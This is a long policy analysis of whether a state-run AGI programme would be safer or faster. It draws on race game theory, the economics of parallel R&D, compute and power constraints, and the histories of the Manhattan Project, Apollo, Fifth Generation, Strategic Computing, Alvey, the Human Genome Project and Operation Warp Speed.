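Their own payoffs do not fully support their conclusion. After they adjust for these arguments, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true in the strict sense. But on these numbers racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival should still race. They intend the numbers only as rough rankings,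 and they also propose verification, penalties for breaking agreements and perhaps threats of sabotage, which would have to provide most of the incentive to hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's better argument is that one country's decision to race affects the other's. They argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced models. Public investment is still generally small compared with what companies spend in the United States and China. If China is not racing, an American programme openly aimed at world dominance might lead it to start. The Soviet case fits this pattern only partly, because Stalin had a small atomic programme before Hiroshima and might have expanded it even without the American bomb.

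Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, warn that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war, or build something nobody can control. They recommend that it carry out safety research and give the results away, even to China, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Unlike a treaty, sharing research needs no inspections. However, some safety research also makes models more useful, and officials might refuse to share that part.

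### Could a national AI project be safer?

Supporters of a national AI project can reply that companies are already racing, and that a state could race more carefully. Aschenbrenner argues that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The leading state could use some of its lead to work on safety, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, take this reply seriously although they reject it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They accept that a single project could apply safeguards everywhere at once and keep dangerous models away from terrorists. It would also be easier to slow down, because fewer developers would have to agree. They rate the risks of four possible paths as follows, where "lock-in"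 means lasting bad rule, such as a permanent dictatorship:

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private development, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

On these ratings, a national project reduces misuse but makes war and lock-in more likely than they are now. The ratings are opinions, and someone who trusted the US government more would rate the risk of lock-in lower. But Barnett and Scher disagree with Aschenbrenner mostly about loss of control, where they see no improvement because a rushed project would have little time for caution.

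A state could probably improve security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means being able to withstand the best-resourced foreign governments. But governments can impose strict security on private companies, as they do on weapons makers. Putting everything in one place would also give an enemy a single target.

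Merging rival teams looks attractive in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but only if enmity stays the same. When nobody knows any team's capability, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. With three American teams and one Chinese team, enmity (e) of 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 50%. Merging the American teams leaves two teams and reduces the risk to zero. But if China sees the merger as a bid for domination and enmity doubles to 1, the risk returns to 50%. If dozens of Chinese developers are serious competitors, as Gul suggests, merging three American ones barely changes the number of teams.

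Whether the United States could slow down and keep its lead depends on how China makes its progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed. Some Chinese capability comes from China's own chips, data and researchers, and some comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If much of it comes from the United States, slowing down would slow China too, and the lead would last longer than eight months. They want American companies to slow down together even without a deal with China, and such a slowdown would not require a national AI project.

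A government with a lead would also have to choose to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present administration would, because it has promised AI dominance while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. The Manhattan Project is not an encouraging precedent either. Late in 1944 its leaders learned that they were years ahead of the rival they had feared, and they kept going at full speed. They still had a war with Japan to finish, and an AI project might have no such reason to continue. But they also had to justify their plants, staff and budget, as the leaders of an AI project would.

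## Does an unlimited state budget change how a technology is developed?

A government can get a technology sooner by funding several routes to it at once, including some that a company would reject as bad investments. But each extra route helps less than the one before, so even a frightened government has a reason to stop adding more. In AI, investors already fund several competing efforts, and developers seem to lack chips, electricity and time more than money.

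The argument for an unlimited budget is that a company stops developing a technology when its expected earnings no longer cover the cost, whereas a government that fears defeat can keep paying through years of failure. The company also ignores most of the benefit to others, because it can't charge them for it. A government needs no customers and can tax and borrow, so it should attempt projects that no company would.

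Most of this is right, and it is a good argument for a large budget, but it doesn't justify an unlimited one.

### Several prototypes at once

In the 1950s, economists at RAND studied how the US Air Force could develop weapons more efficiently. One of their ideas was to fund several rival technical approaches at once, known as parallel paths, to raise the chance that one works in time. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that this best suits projects that aim for a large advance, when nobody can tell which design is best and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

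Richard Nelson published a fuller version in 1961, with a numerical example. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out and extends that example. In the example, the Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which tests show whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes only one aircraft, and it picks a good design if it has one.

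With one prototype, the expected cost in millions is 10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = 90. With two, the chance that both designs are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the expected cost is 20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = 88. The same assumptions give the rest of this table:

| Strategy | Expected cost (millions of dollars) | Expected time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 |
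| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 |
| Five at once | 103.9 | 42.3 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 |

The second prototype pays for itself because it makes the Air Force less likely to end up with only a poor design. Each further prototype saves time but raises the cost. Scherer added the last row because Nelson had left out the cheapest and slowest strategy, which is to build one prototype, test it, and start again if it is poor.

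The best number of prototypes therefore depends on what a delay costs. Nelson assumed $1 million a month, which makes three the best choice. Even at $4 million a month, the best choice would be only four.

Hurrying also has a less obvious cost, because a programme that runs all its trials at once can't save money by cancelling further trials once an early one succeeds. In a harder case, Scherer assumes each trial has only a 1% chance of success. If the developer runs every trial in a single year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance that at least one works. If it spreads them over four years, the saving lets it plan for up to 264 trials, which raises the chance to 93%. The average wait is still less than two years.

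### The routes to bomb material

The Manhattan Project is the standard historical example of parallel paths, and Nelson used it too. In May 1942 Bush asked James Conant to make recommendations on every approach to the bomb, regardless of cost. Atomic Archive lists four methods of making the bomb material. Three separated uranium-235, the rare form of the metal, from ordinary uranium: gaseous diffusion pushed uranium gas through a very fine barrier, the centrifuge spun it, and the electromagnetic method sorted the atoms with magnets. The fourth made plutonium in a reactor. Scherer counts five methods, at about $100 million each, probably because he treats heavy-water and graphite reactors as separate methods.

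Conant's committee could not identify a leading method, so it recommended pursuing all of them. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes a letter in which Conant warned Bush that dropping any might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Groves took the same view in October, saying that if one method was good and another promising, the Army should build both because "Time was more important than money".

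Nobody knew how much material a bomb needed. When Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate was, they said within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

Even so, officials did not fund everything. In November 1942, the committee that oversaw the project cancelled the centrifuge and moved the other methods to full-scale plants without a pilot stage, according to Atomic Archive. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* describes an argument a few weeks later over the size of the electromagnetic plant. A review committee wanted only a small plant because it doubted that the method could produce enough uranium. Conant wanted a larger one, and they settled on an intermediate size.

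The best evidence for the state's patience comes from 1944, when the Manhattan Project continued through setbacks that might well have stopped a company with no customers. By that spring, neither of the uranium methods was enriching the metal enough. Then tests showed that plutonium atoms split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples had suggested. This ruled out the simplest plutonium bomb, a gun that fires one piece of material into another, because the chain reaction would start too early and the bomb would fizzle. As Lenfle points out, the Project now had plutonium but no workable bomb design for it, and a gun design for uranium but no uranium enriched enough to use in it.

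The Army kept paying, and two backup methods saved the programme. One was implosion, which squeezes plutonium with explosives. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had kept a small group working on it, and in July 1944 he reorganised the laboratory around it in two weeks. The other was thermal diffusion, a way of enriching uranium that the project had discarded at the start. Groves added it back and gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant made of 21 copies of an experimental one. By the spring of 1945 the three uranium methods were working in sequence, each further enriching the uranium from the one before.

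This last step goes beyond Nelson's example, in which the Air Force keeps one design and discards the others. A backup can be worth more than its own chance of success suggests if it can be combined with another approach. But the Army could fall back on thermal diffusion only because a physicist, Philip Abelson, had been developing it independently for the Navy, in a much smaller programme. The Manhattan Project had not kept that route open, even with its budget.

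### What decides the number of routes?

According to Lenfle, RAND's researchers found that the benefit of adding another route falls rapidly after the first three or four. A hypothetical example shows why, and what a richer or more frightened funder does differently.

Suppose each route to a technology costs $2 billion and has a 40% chance of working, independently of the others, and that one success is enough. A company values success at $10 billion, while a state values it at $25 billion because it also counts benefits the company can't sell. The second route matters only if the first fails, so it adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% to the chance of success. The third matters only if the first two fail, and so on.

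| Route | Added chance of success | Worth to the company (billions) | Worth to the state (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | $4.0 | $10.0 |
| Second | 24% | $2.4 | $6.0 |
| Third | 14.4% | $1.4 | $3.6 |
| Fourth | 8.6% | $0.9 | $2.2 |
| Fifth | 5.2% | $0.5 | $1.3 |

The company funds two routes, which give it a 64% chance of success. It doesn't fund a third because that would cost $2 billion and be worth $1.4 billion. The state funds four routes and has an 87% chance of success. A fifth would cost more than it is worth.

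The state and a company follow the same rule and differ only in the value they put on success. A company that could collect $25 billion from success would also fund four routes. The number of routes rises slowly with that value. The state would have to value success at about $39 billion to fund a fifth route, and at almost $500 billion to fund a tenth. Only a state that put an infinite value on success would keep adding routes forever, and it would spend nothing on anything else.

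In this example, the state's extra money mainly buys time. If nobody were in a hurry, even the company would try one route after another until one worked, as long as untried routes remained, because each attempt would be worth $4 billion and cost $2 billion. It would spend $5 billion on average, while the state spends $8 billion to try four routes at once. The time saved is worth a great deal in a war and perhaps less in a race without a clear finish line.

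All of this assumes that the routes fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that there is a 40% chance of a shared flaw that makes every route fail, and that without the flaw each route has a two-in-three chance of working. Each route still has a 40% chance overall. In this case, however, the company funds one route and the state funds two, and no budget can raise the chance of success above 60%.

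AI is probably closer to this second case. The leading developers all train large neural networks on similar data with similar chips, so if that approach can't reach AGI, they will probably all fail. Paying for another similar company would add little. Scherer warns that a single organisation running several trials may favour the same broad approach in all of them, and a national AI project would have to guard against that.

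### When nobody expects the money to stop

Pursuing several approaches at once works only if the funder shuts down the ones that fail. An unlimited budget makes this harder because organisations expect to be rescued when they overspend. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied this problem in the state-owned companies of socialist economies and called it the soft budget constraint.

Suppose a ministry has spent $2 billion on a project when it learns that finishing will cost another $3 billion and produce something worth only $4 billion. Had it known this at the start, it would not have spent the $5 billion. But the first $2 billion is gone, so finishing now looks like a gain of $1 billion, and the ministry pays. Managers who can predict this have little reason to choose projects carefully or report bad news early. A private company can make the same mistake, but when it runs out of cash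 it has to persuade new investors, who can refuse.

Qian and Xu (1998) argue in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* that a generous state may fund fewer routes to a technology than a market would. A state that knows it will be bad at stopping projects screens them more strictly before they start, so its officials reject some promising ideas and delay others. Qian and Xu find that the losses are greatest when people know little in advance and when early research is cheap. They use this to explain why centralised economies did so badly in computers but not in nuclear or aerospace technology.

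AI resembles both groups. A small experiment with a new training method is cheap and hard to judge beforehand, as early computing projects were, while a large data centre is expensive but engineers know how to build one. If Qian and Xu are right, a state programme would be better at building data centres for the methods everyone already uses than at finding the new methods that parallel paths are supposed to provide.

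The Manhattan Project seems to have avoided the worst of this. Its leaders cancelled the centrifuge after only six months, and the war gave them a deadline. The fear of investigation that Byrnes described to Roosevelt discouraged waste, but it also made the project very hard to stop before it had produced a bomb. A peacetime AI programme would also be very hard to stop, but it would not have a wartime deadline.

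### What would more money buy in AI?

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a national AI project could carry out a training run of up to 2 × 10²⁹ operations (individual calculations) by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times as large as the largest run at the time and 10,000 times as large as the run that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They thought a national project would bring a run of this size forward by about two years.

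They made the estimate in two ways. First, they calculated that a project spending $244 billion a year for three years could buy enough chips to perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Second, they extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumed that the government would pool most of the country's chips. That gave the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

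Both methods assume that nearly all these chips work on one model for 100 days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides developers' use of compute into research, training and inference (running finished models for users). A pooled project would have to take chips away from research and inference, including chips that serve paying customers. Berg and Ho also assume ample money and political support. They acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that they have not accounted for how the extra demand would affect prices.

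Four companies are spending about three times Berg and Ho's annual budget in 2026, but the largest training run with a public estimate is about a two-hundredth of the size they projected for a national project. That run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations according to Our World in Data, a little more than twice the record when Berg and Ho wrote. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so there may be larger runs, but it is unlikely that any is 200 times larger.

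The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If the largest training run grew at that rate from GPT-6 Astra, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2030. In theory, a national project could still reach that scale more than two years sooner, mostly by pooling chips, because companies are already supplying more money than the projection required.

It is less clear that anyone should want such a run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. Vladimir Nesov replies that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. But it includes models that advanced the frontier with about a two-thousandth of the compute in Berg and Ho's projection.

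Better methods can evidently replace a lot of compute, and a larger model is not necessarily a better one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. A government that set a target for the number of operations used in training could therefore meet it without having the best model.

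### What money loosens slowly

Some AI developers already have more money than they can turn into compute. Klein describes tight supplies of AI chips and memory. He quotes a filing for prospective shareholders in which Anthropic gives "constraints on available compute" as one reason for developing its own data centres.

If a government added $100 billion to the demand for AI chips tomorrow, the main effect would be higher prices. The government could order manufacturers to serve it first, but that would only take chips from other buyers, not increase the supply. If the United States did this, the buyers who lost out would mainly be American companies, since 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

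Over several years, more money does produce more chips, because manufacturers build factories. But private money is already funding a very fast expansion, which a state programme would have to speed up further. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

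Electricity takes longer, as power stations of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken around five years to build. Berg and Ho thought that a national project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the project could get this much power because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could claim that power or speed up existing projects under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets the president put government orders first.

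Their figure of 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low. At the power rating they use for today's servers, 27 million H100s would need about 38 gigawatts. They expect chips to become 40% more efficient each year, which would reduce the total to between 14 and 19 gigawatts after two or three years. They appear to reach 7.4 by assuming that a chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed uses only 40% of its rated power. In practice, chips use most of their rated power during training. Needing 14 to 19 gigawatts would not rule out the project, especially if the work were spread over several sites, but the gas plants planned for 2027 would not supply enough power.

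The supply of skilled people is another limit. Adding more of them saves less and less time, as Scherer noted of weapons programmes. This limit may be easing because AI now does some of the research, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much. But AI needs compute to do research, so replacing people with AI puts more pressure on the supply of chips.

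Extra money may do least to speed up experiments that depend on each other's results. Developers test many training methods on a small scale before they commit to a long and expensive run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told a podcast that such tests are essential, according to Transformer. Berg and Ho accept that the need for these tests could delay a national project, and suggest it may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than expected. Scherer's analysis is consistent with this, since working in sequence becomes more attractive when developers learn something from each attempt that helps with the next.

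Groves dealt with this problem by having engineers design plants while scientists were still doing the basic research, and he accepted that some of the work would be wasted. AI companies similarly build data centres before they know exactly what they will train in them. But if a developer jumps to a training run 200 times larger than any before and the method turns out to be wrong, it loses 100 days of computing on most of the country's chips.

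Developers will soon be unable to make up for limited chips by training models for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Eventually a run takes so long that a competitor can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first with a better model. If runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute could slow after 2027 unless developers use more chips at once. Pooling chips would then be more valuable than it is now.

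Developers are also considering limits unrelated to money. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on levels of capability and commit not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), presents the company's own data and discusses how to measure those levels. A state could speed up development by overruling such limits, without needing a larger budget.

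### Do investors already pay like a state?

Klein finds that six large technology companies have increased their quarterly capital spending sevenfold since the end of 2022, and threefold since the start of 2025. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an analyst's forecast that four of them would spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate in cash. If that total includes 2026, it already looks low given what the companies have since told investors. Lenders and shareholders will have to cover the difference, and the revenue they are paying for may not come.

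Investors also fund parallel paths. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all train their own large models, so investors pay for at least as many developers as the state does in the worked example. Scherer expects society to want more paths than private companies would choose, because companies keep only part of the benefit. He adds that competition to be first may narrow this difference, and in AI it seems to have done so. Investors fund variety less well, and Chessen and Martell want the government to fill that gap.

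The larger difference is that private money could stop suddenly. Investors support the AI boom because they expect a return, and they could all change their minds in the same month. A government that still feared defeat could then keep several developers going, just when chips and engineers had become easier to get. State money would make the most difference then, but Kornai's problem would also be at its worst, because every failing company would ask for a rescue on grounds of national security.

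It is uncertain whether a government would be the more patient funder. The Manhattan Project was funded during a war, by a Congress that mostly didn't know what the money was for. Genesis has neither advantage, and the House and Senate drafts for 2027 both offer it much less than the White House requested.

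## What did earlier state-funded technology programmes achieve?

Apollo, the Human Genome Project and Operation Warp Speed reached their main goals, as the Manhattan Project had. American energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s mostly did not. The closest precedents for a state-funded AI programme are three government programmes of the early 1980s, in Japan, the United States and Britain, which also missed their main goals. They produced trained people and useful research, but few products and nothing close to an intelligent machine.

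| Programme | Years | Public money | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | ¥54 billion ($417 million) | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | Working prototypes, hardly any commercial use |
| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Machine intelligence | Some useful parts, no intelligent machine |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983–1988 | £200 million planned, plus £150 million from industry | A more competitive computing industry | Closer research links, few products |
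| Apollo (US) | 1960–1973 | $19.4 billion | People on the Moon and safely back | Six landings |
| Energy research (US) | 1974–2008 | $118 billion at 2008 prices | Secure, affordable and clean energy | Some useful technologies, continued dependence on oil |
| Human Genome Project (US share) | 1990–2003 | $2.7 billion at 1991 prices | The sequence of human DNA | Finished two years early |
| Operation Warp Speed (US) | 2020–2021 | About $18 billion | Covid-19 vaccines by January 2021 | Two vaccines in use by December 2020 |

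### Japan's fifth generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge. It set up a research institute, ICOT, and staffed it largely with engineers on loan from computer companies. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

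Researchers on Japan's Fifth Generation project bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. By 1992 they had a prototype with about 1,000 processors working in parallel. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* calls it the fastest symbol-processing machine and describes programs for legal reasoning and writing software.

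Hardly anyone outside Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project used the technology it developed. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged its economic impact so far to be "probably close to zero", though he expected it might become enormous, which has not happened. Ordinary computers soon became fast enough to make the project's specialised machines unnecessary, and today's leading AI models learn from data instead of following rules written by people.

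One defence against this criticism is only half right. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that industrial competitiveness was never the goal and that the government was paying for basic research to benefit the whole world. But Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, quotes his own summary of the goals from ten years earlier, which included systems for the "major computer applications of the next decade" as well as original research and national prestige.

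The clearest benefit was training. Thayer Watkins, drawing on a 1992 New York Times article, credits the project with teaching advanced computer science to hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers. ICOT's own staff was far smaller, so the figure presumably includes engineers at the companies.

Japan had done better with an earlier project. In the mid-1970s its government brought companies together to catch up with the United States in advanced chips. Cunningham and Gök (2012), in *The Impact and Effectiveness of Policies to Support Collaboration for R&D*, cite research that attributes the project's success to a clear focus on one industry and to companies' willingness to cooperate as well as compete. Catching up is also easier than leading because someone else has already shown what works, and the Fifth Generation's engineers had nobody to copy.

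### Strategic Computing

The US programme came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives the fullest history. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its funding before the book was finished, and never gave Roland and Shiman complete access to its records. They are therefore independent of the agency, though perhaps not very sympathetic to it.

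DARPA planned to advance chips, computer designs and AI software together, so that each would be ready when the others needed it. It intended the resulting machines to run ten billion instructions a second and to see, hear, speak and think like a person. To win military support, the agency promised a robotic vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-management software for the Navy, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology.

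DARPA never got the parts to work together. It had counted on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, but researchers could not build one that worked across many tasks. Computer vision was also not good enough for the vehicle to do what DARPA had promised. The agency cancelled both the vehicle and the pilot's assistant.

Other parts of the programme worked. Speech recognition met or exceeded its goals, and the Navy got two useful planning systems. Software called DART helped the military plan transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART alone justified everything the programme spent on AI, but they give no calculation to support it.

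Some of the programme's problems came from its management. Robert Kahn, who conceived it, wanted to develop general technology and see what it made possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted specific products with delivery dates, because Congress would pay for those. They got the money without settling the disagreement, and both left in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme.

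But better managers might not have saved Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman contrast it with Apollo, whose managers could plan the whole system because every component existed or was within reach. Strategic Computing depended on components that nobody had invented, and they write that "no rational plan can hope to connect them in advance". This is probably too strong as a general rule, since the Manhattan Project also built plants before the research for them was finished, but it describes what went wrong with Strategic Computing.

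DARPA also concentrated its purchases of parallel computers on Intel and a start-up called Thinking Machines, which together came to have about two-thirds of the market. Congress's auditors criticised this in May 1993, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the following year. By then DARPA had given up on machine intelligence and turned to high-performance computing. It closed Strategic Computing in June 1993 without a public assessment of the programme. Roland and Shiman think Congress should require one whenever it funds a project this large.

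### Alvey

Keliher (1987) observes in *Policy-making in information technology* that Margaret Thatcher's government advocated disengaging from the market, yet put public money into one of Britain's fastest-growing industries. Ministers argued that no single company could be expected to respond to Japan's programme.

Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, records that universities would do £50 million of research entirely at public expense. Companies would do £300 million and pay for half of it, which brought the public share to £200 million. John Alvey's committee, which proposed the plan, had wanted the state to pay 90% of the cost of some company projects. Ministers refused because they thought companies with so little of their own money at stake might do research for its own sake.

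The official 1991 evaluation of Alvey, summarised by Cunningham and Gök, was fairly favourable. The programme supported more than 300 projects, nearly 200 of which brought together university and company researchers. The benefits exceeded the costs for most of the academic teams and about three-quarters of the industrial ones. But the evaluators did not set out to measure the programme's wider impact, and a project can benefit a team without benefiting the country when the state pays half the cost or more.

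Ostler (1990), who had helped run the programme that followed Alvey, was much harsher in *The Alvey Programme*. He wrote that the results the government had publicly intended "have not materialized". Britain had less of an advanced chip industry than when Alvey began. The directorate had also bought a new and untried computer in bulk from the British company GEC on patriotic grounds, which its director later called an expensive mistake.

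That director, Oakley, largely agrees in *Look Back in Alvey* that the programme led to few commercial successes, though he credits it with better links between companies and universities and a pool of skilled people. He blames years of high interest rates for discouraging companies from investing in what the researchers had produced. As a former director, he has an obvious reason to blame the economy, but the official evaluation also concluded that research support alone could not make an industry competitive.

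### Would more money have helped?

These programmes were tiny by today's standards. Before adjusting for inflation (prices have more than doubled since), the four largest American technology companies now spend as much in about 12 hours as Strategic Computing's ten-year budget. A supporter of a much larger state programme could reasonably argue that the 1980s programmes never had enough money to succeed.

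One of Strategic Computing's later goals was a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second by 1996. At that speed, the training run for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would take about 30 million years. No government could have bought enough chips in 1983 to make up the difference.

DARPA's planners were right that AI would need many processors working at once, but wrong about the software. Roland and Shiman explain that most AI programs of the time reasoned one step after another, which made them hard to run on parallel machines. Neural networks, which do suit such machines, were a sideline. In 1989 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used a small neural network to steer a van, but DARPA had not built its plan around neural networks.

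The United States and Britain had also misjudged their rival. The American lead in AI and software engineering grew during the decade, and some supporters of Strategic Computing concluded that Japan had already been taking the wrong approach when the United States responded. Fear of Japan did have some useful effects. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thinks the project's main influence abroad was on how governments organised research. European companies and universities had previously had very little contact, even within one country.

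### Apollo and the energy crises

President John F. Kennedy asked Congress in 1961 to commit to a Moon landing before the end of the decade, and NASA achieved it in July 1969. About 400,000 people worked on Apollo at its peak, mostly for contractors. NASA usually held a competition to choose one company for each major part, then used its own engineers to check the work. It controlled design changes across thousands of suppliers with methods borrowed from the Air Force's missile programmes. To save time, it tested the Saturn V rocket as a whole instead of adding one stage at a time.

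This did not prevent serious mistakes. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and NASA had to redesign the spacecraft. But Congress kept paying, and the goal did not change. Support faded once NASA had reached that goal. The agency cancelled the last planned missions, and nobody has landed on the Moon since December 1972.

The federal government spent an average of $7 billion a year on energy research at its height, between 1975 and 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service (in 2008 prices). That equals Apollo's annual average and is well above the Manhattan Project's $4 billion. Because the economy had grown, energy research took a smaller share of it than the earlier programmes had, but a lack of money does not explain the difference in results.

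Goals and customers explain more of the difference between the energy programmes and NASA's. Energy officials wanted varied sources of energy, commercial products and a cleaner environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. NASA could use an expensive rocket, but private buyers would not choose an expensive fuel over cheap oil.

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation shows the problem most clearly. Congress created it in 1980 to help companies make fuel from coal and shale, with a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. Oil prices then fell, the Reagan administration withdrew its support, and the corporation closed in 1986, far short of that target. Even if the engineers had solved every technical problem, the companies could not have sold the fuel at a profit. Smaller state-funded projects, including research on efficient refrigerators and windows, did better.

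### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. The US National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy led the project, and laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China took part. Researchers spent the early years mapping the genome and making sequencing cheaper.

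In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, to sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million and sell access to the results. Celera planned to break the whole genome into small fragments, read them and reassemble them by computer. The publicly funded laboratories first sorted the DNA into larger pieces whose positions they knew, which was slower but made assembly easier.

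The public Human Genome Project responded to Celera's announcement by moving its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promising a draft before then. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, increased its funding within days of the announcement. Both sides presented drafts at the White House in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003.

Competition probably made the public project faster. It is harder to conclude that a company could have done the work alone for a tenth of the price, because Celera benefited from years of publicly funded research on methods and used the public laboratories' data in its own assembly. Those laboratories had been releasing their data within 24 hours since 1996.

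Private ownership also reduced later work on the genes involved. The economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first, and temporarily controlled, with genes that had been public from the start. She found 20% to 30% less subsequent research and product development on Celera's genes.

The project also had a practical definition of "finished". The laboratories aimed to cover 95% of the gene-containing regions, with no more than one error in 10,000 letters, and by April 2003 they had covered about 99%. The scientists could therefore agree that they had done what they promised, even though about 8% of the whole genome remained unread until 2022, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of 2003 could not handle.

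### Operation Warp Speed

Warp Speed began in May 2020 and supported six vaccines, two using each of three technologies. The government paid companies to manufacture doses before trials had ended, accepting that it might have to throw them away.

Warp Speed offered companies different terms. Moderna received development money as well as an order. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, but it got a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Its partner, BioNTech, had development funding from the German government, so public money helped develop that vaccine too.

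American regulators authorised both vaccines in December 2020 and Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021. They did not authorise a fourth, from Novavax, until 2022, and they never authorised the other two. If the government had backed only one company, it could easily have chosen one that finished late or not at all.

Vaccine delivery was less impressive than development. An early goal was 300 million doses by January 2021, but manufacturers had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. Earlier research also contributed a lot to the speed of development. Researchers had worked for decades on messenger RNA, the basis of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, and had already learned from related coronaviruses which protein to target and how to stabilise it.

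### How much of a pattern is there?

Four conditions might explain why some programmes succeeded: a clear test of completion, science that was ready for engineering, a guaranteed buyer and several competing suppliers. The entries below are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Programme | Clear test | Science ready | Guaranteed buyer | Competing suppliers | Reached main goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
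| Manhattan Project | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Rival methods, few rival firms | Yes |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only when bidding | Yes |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Mostly | Yes, public funders | From 1998 | Yes |
| Warp Speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fifth Generation | No | No | No | No | No |
| Strategic Computing | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Alvey | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
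| Energy research | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| AGI programme today | No | Partly | No, but a large market | Yes | Unknown |

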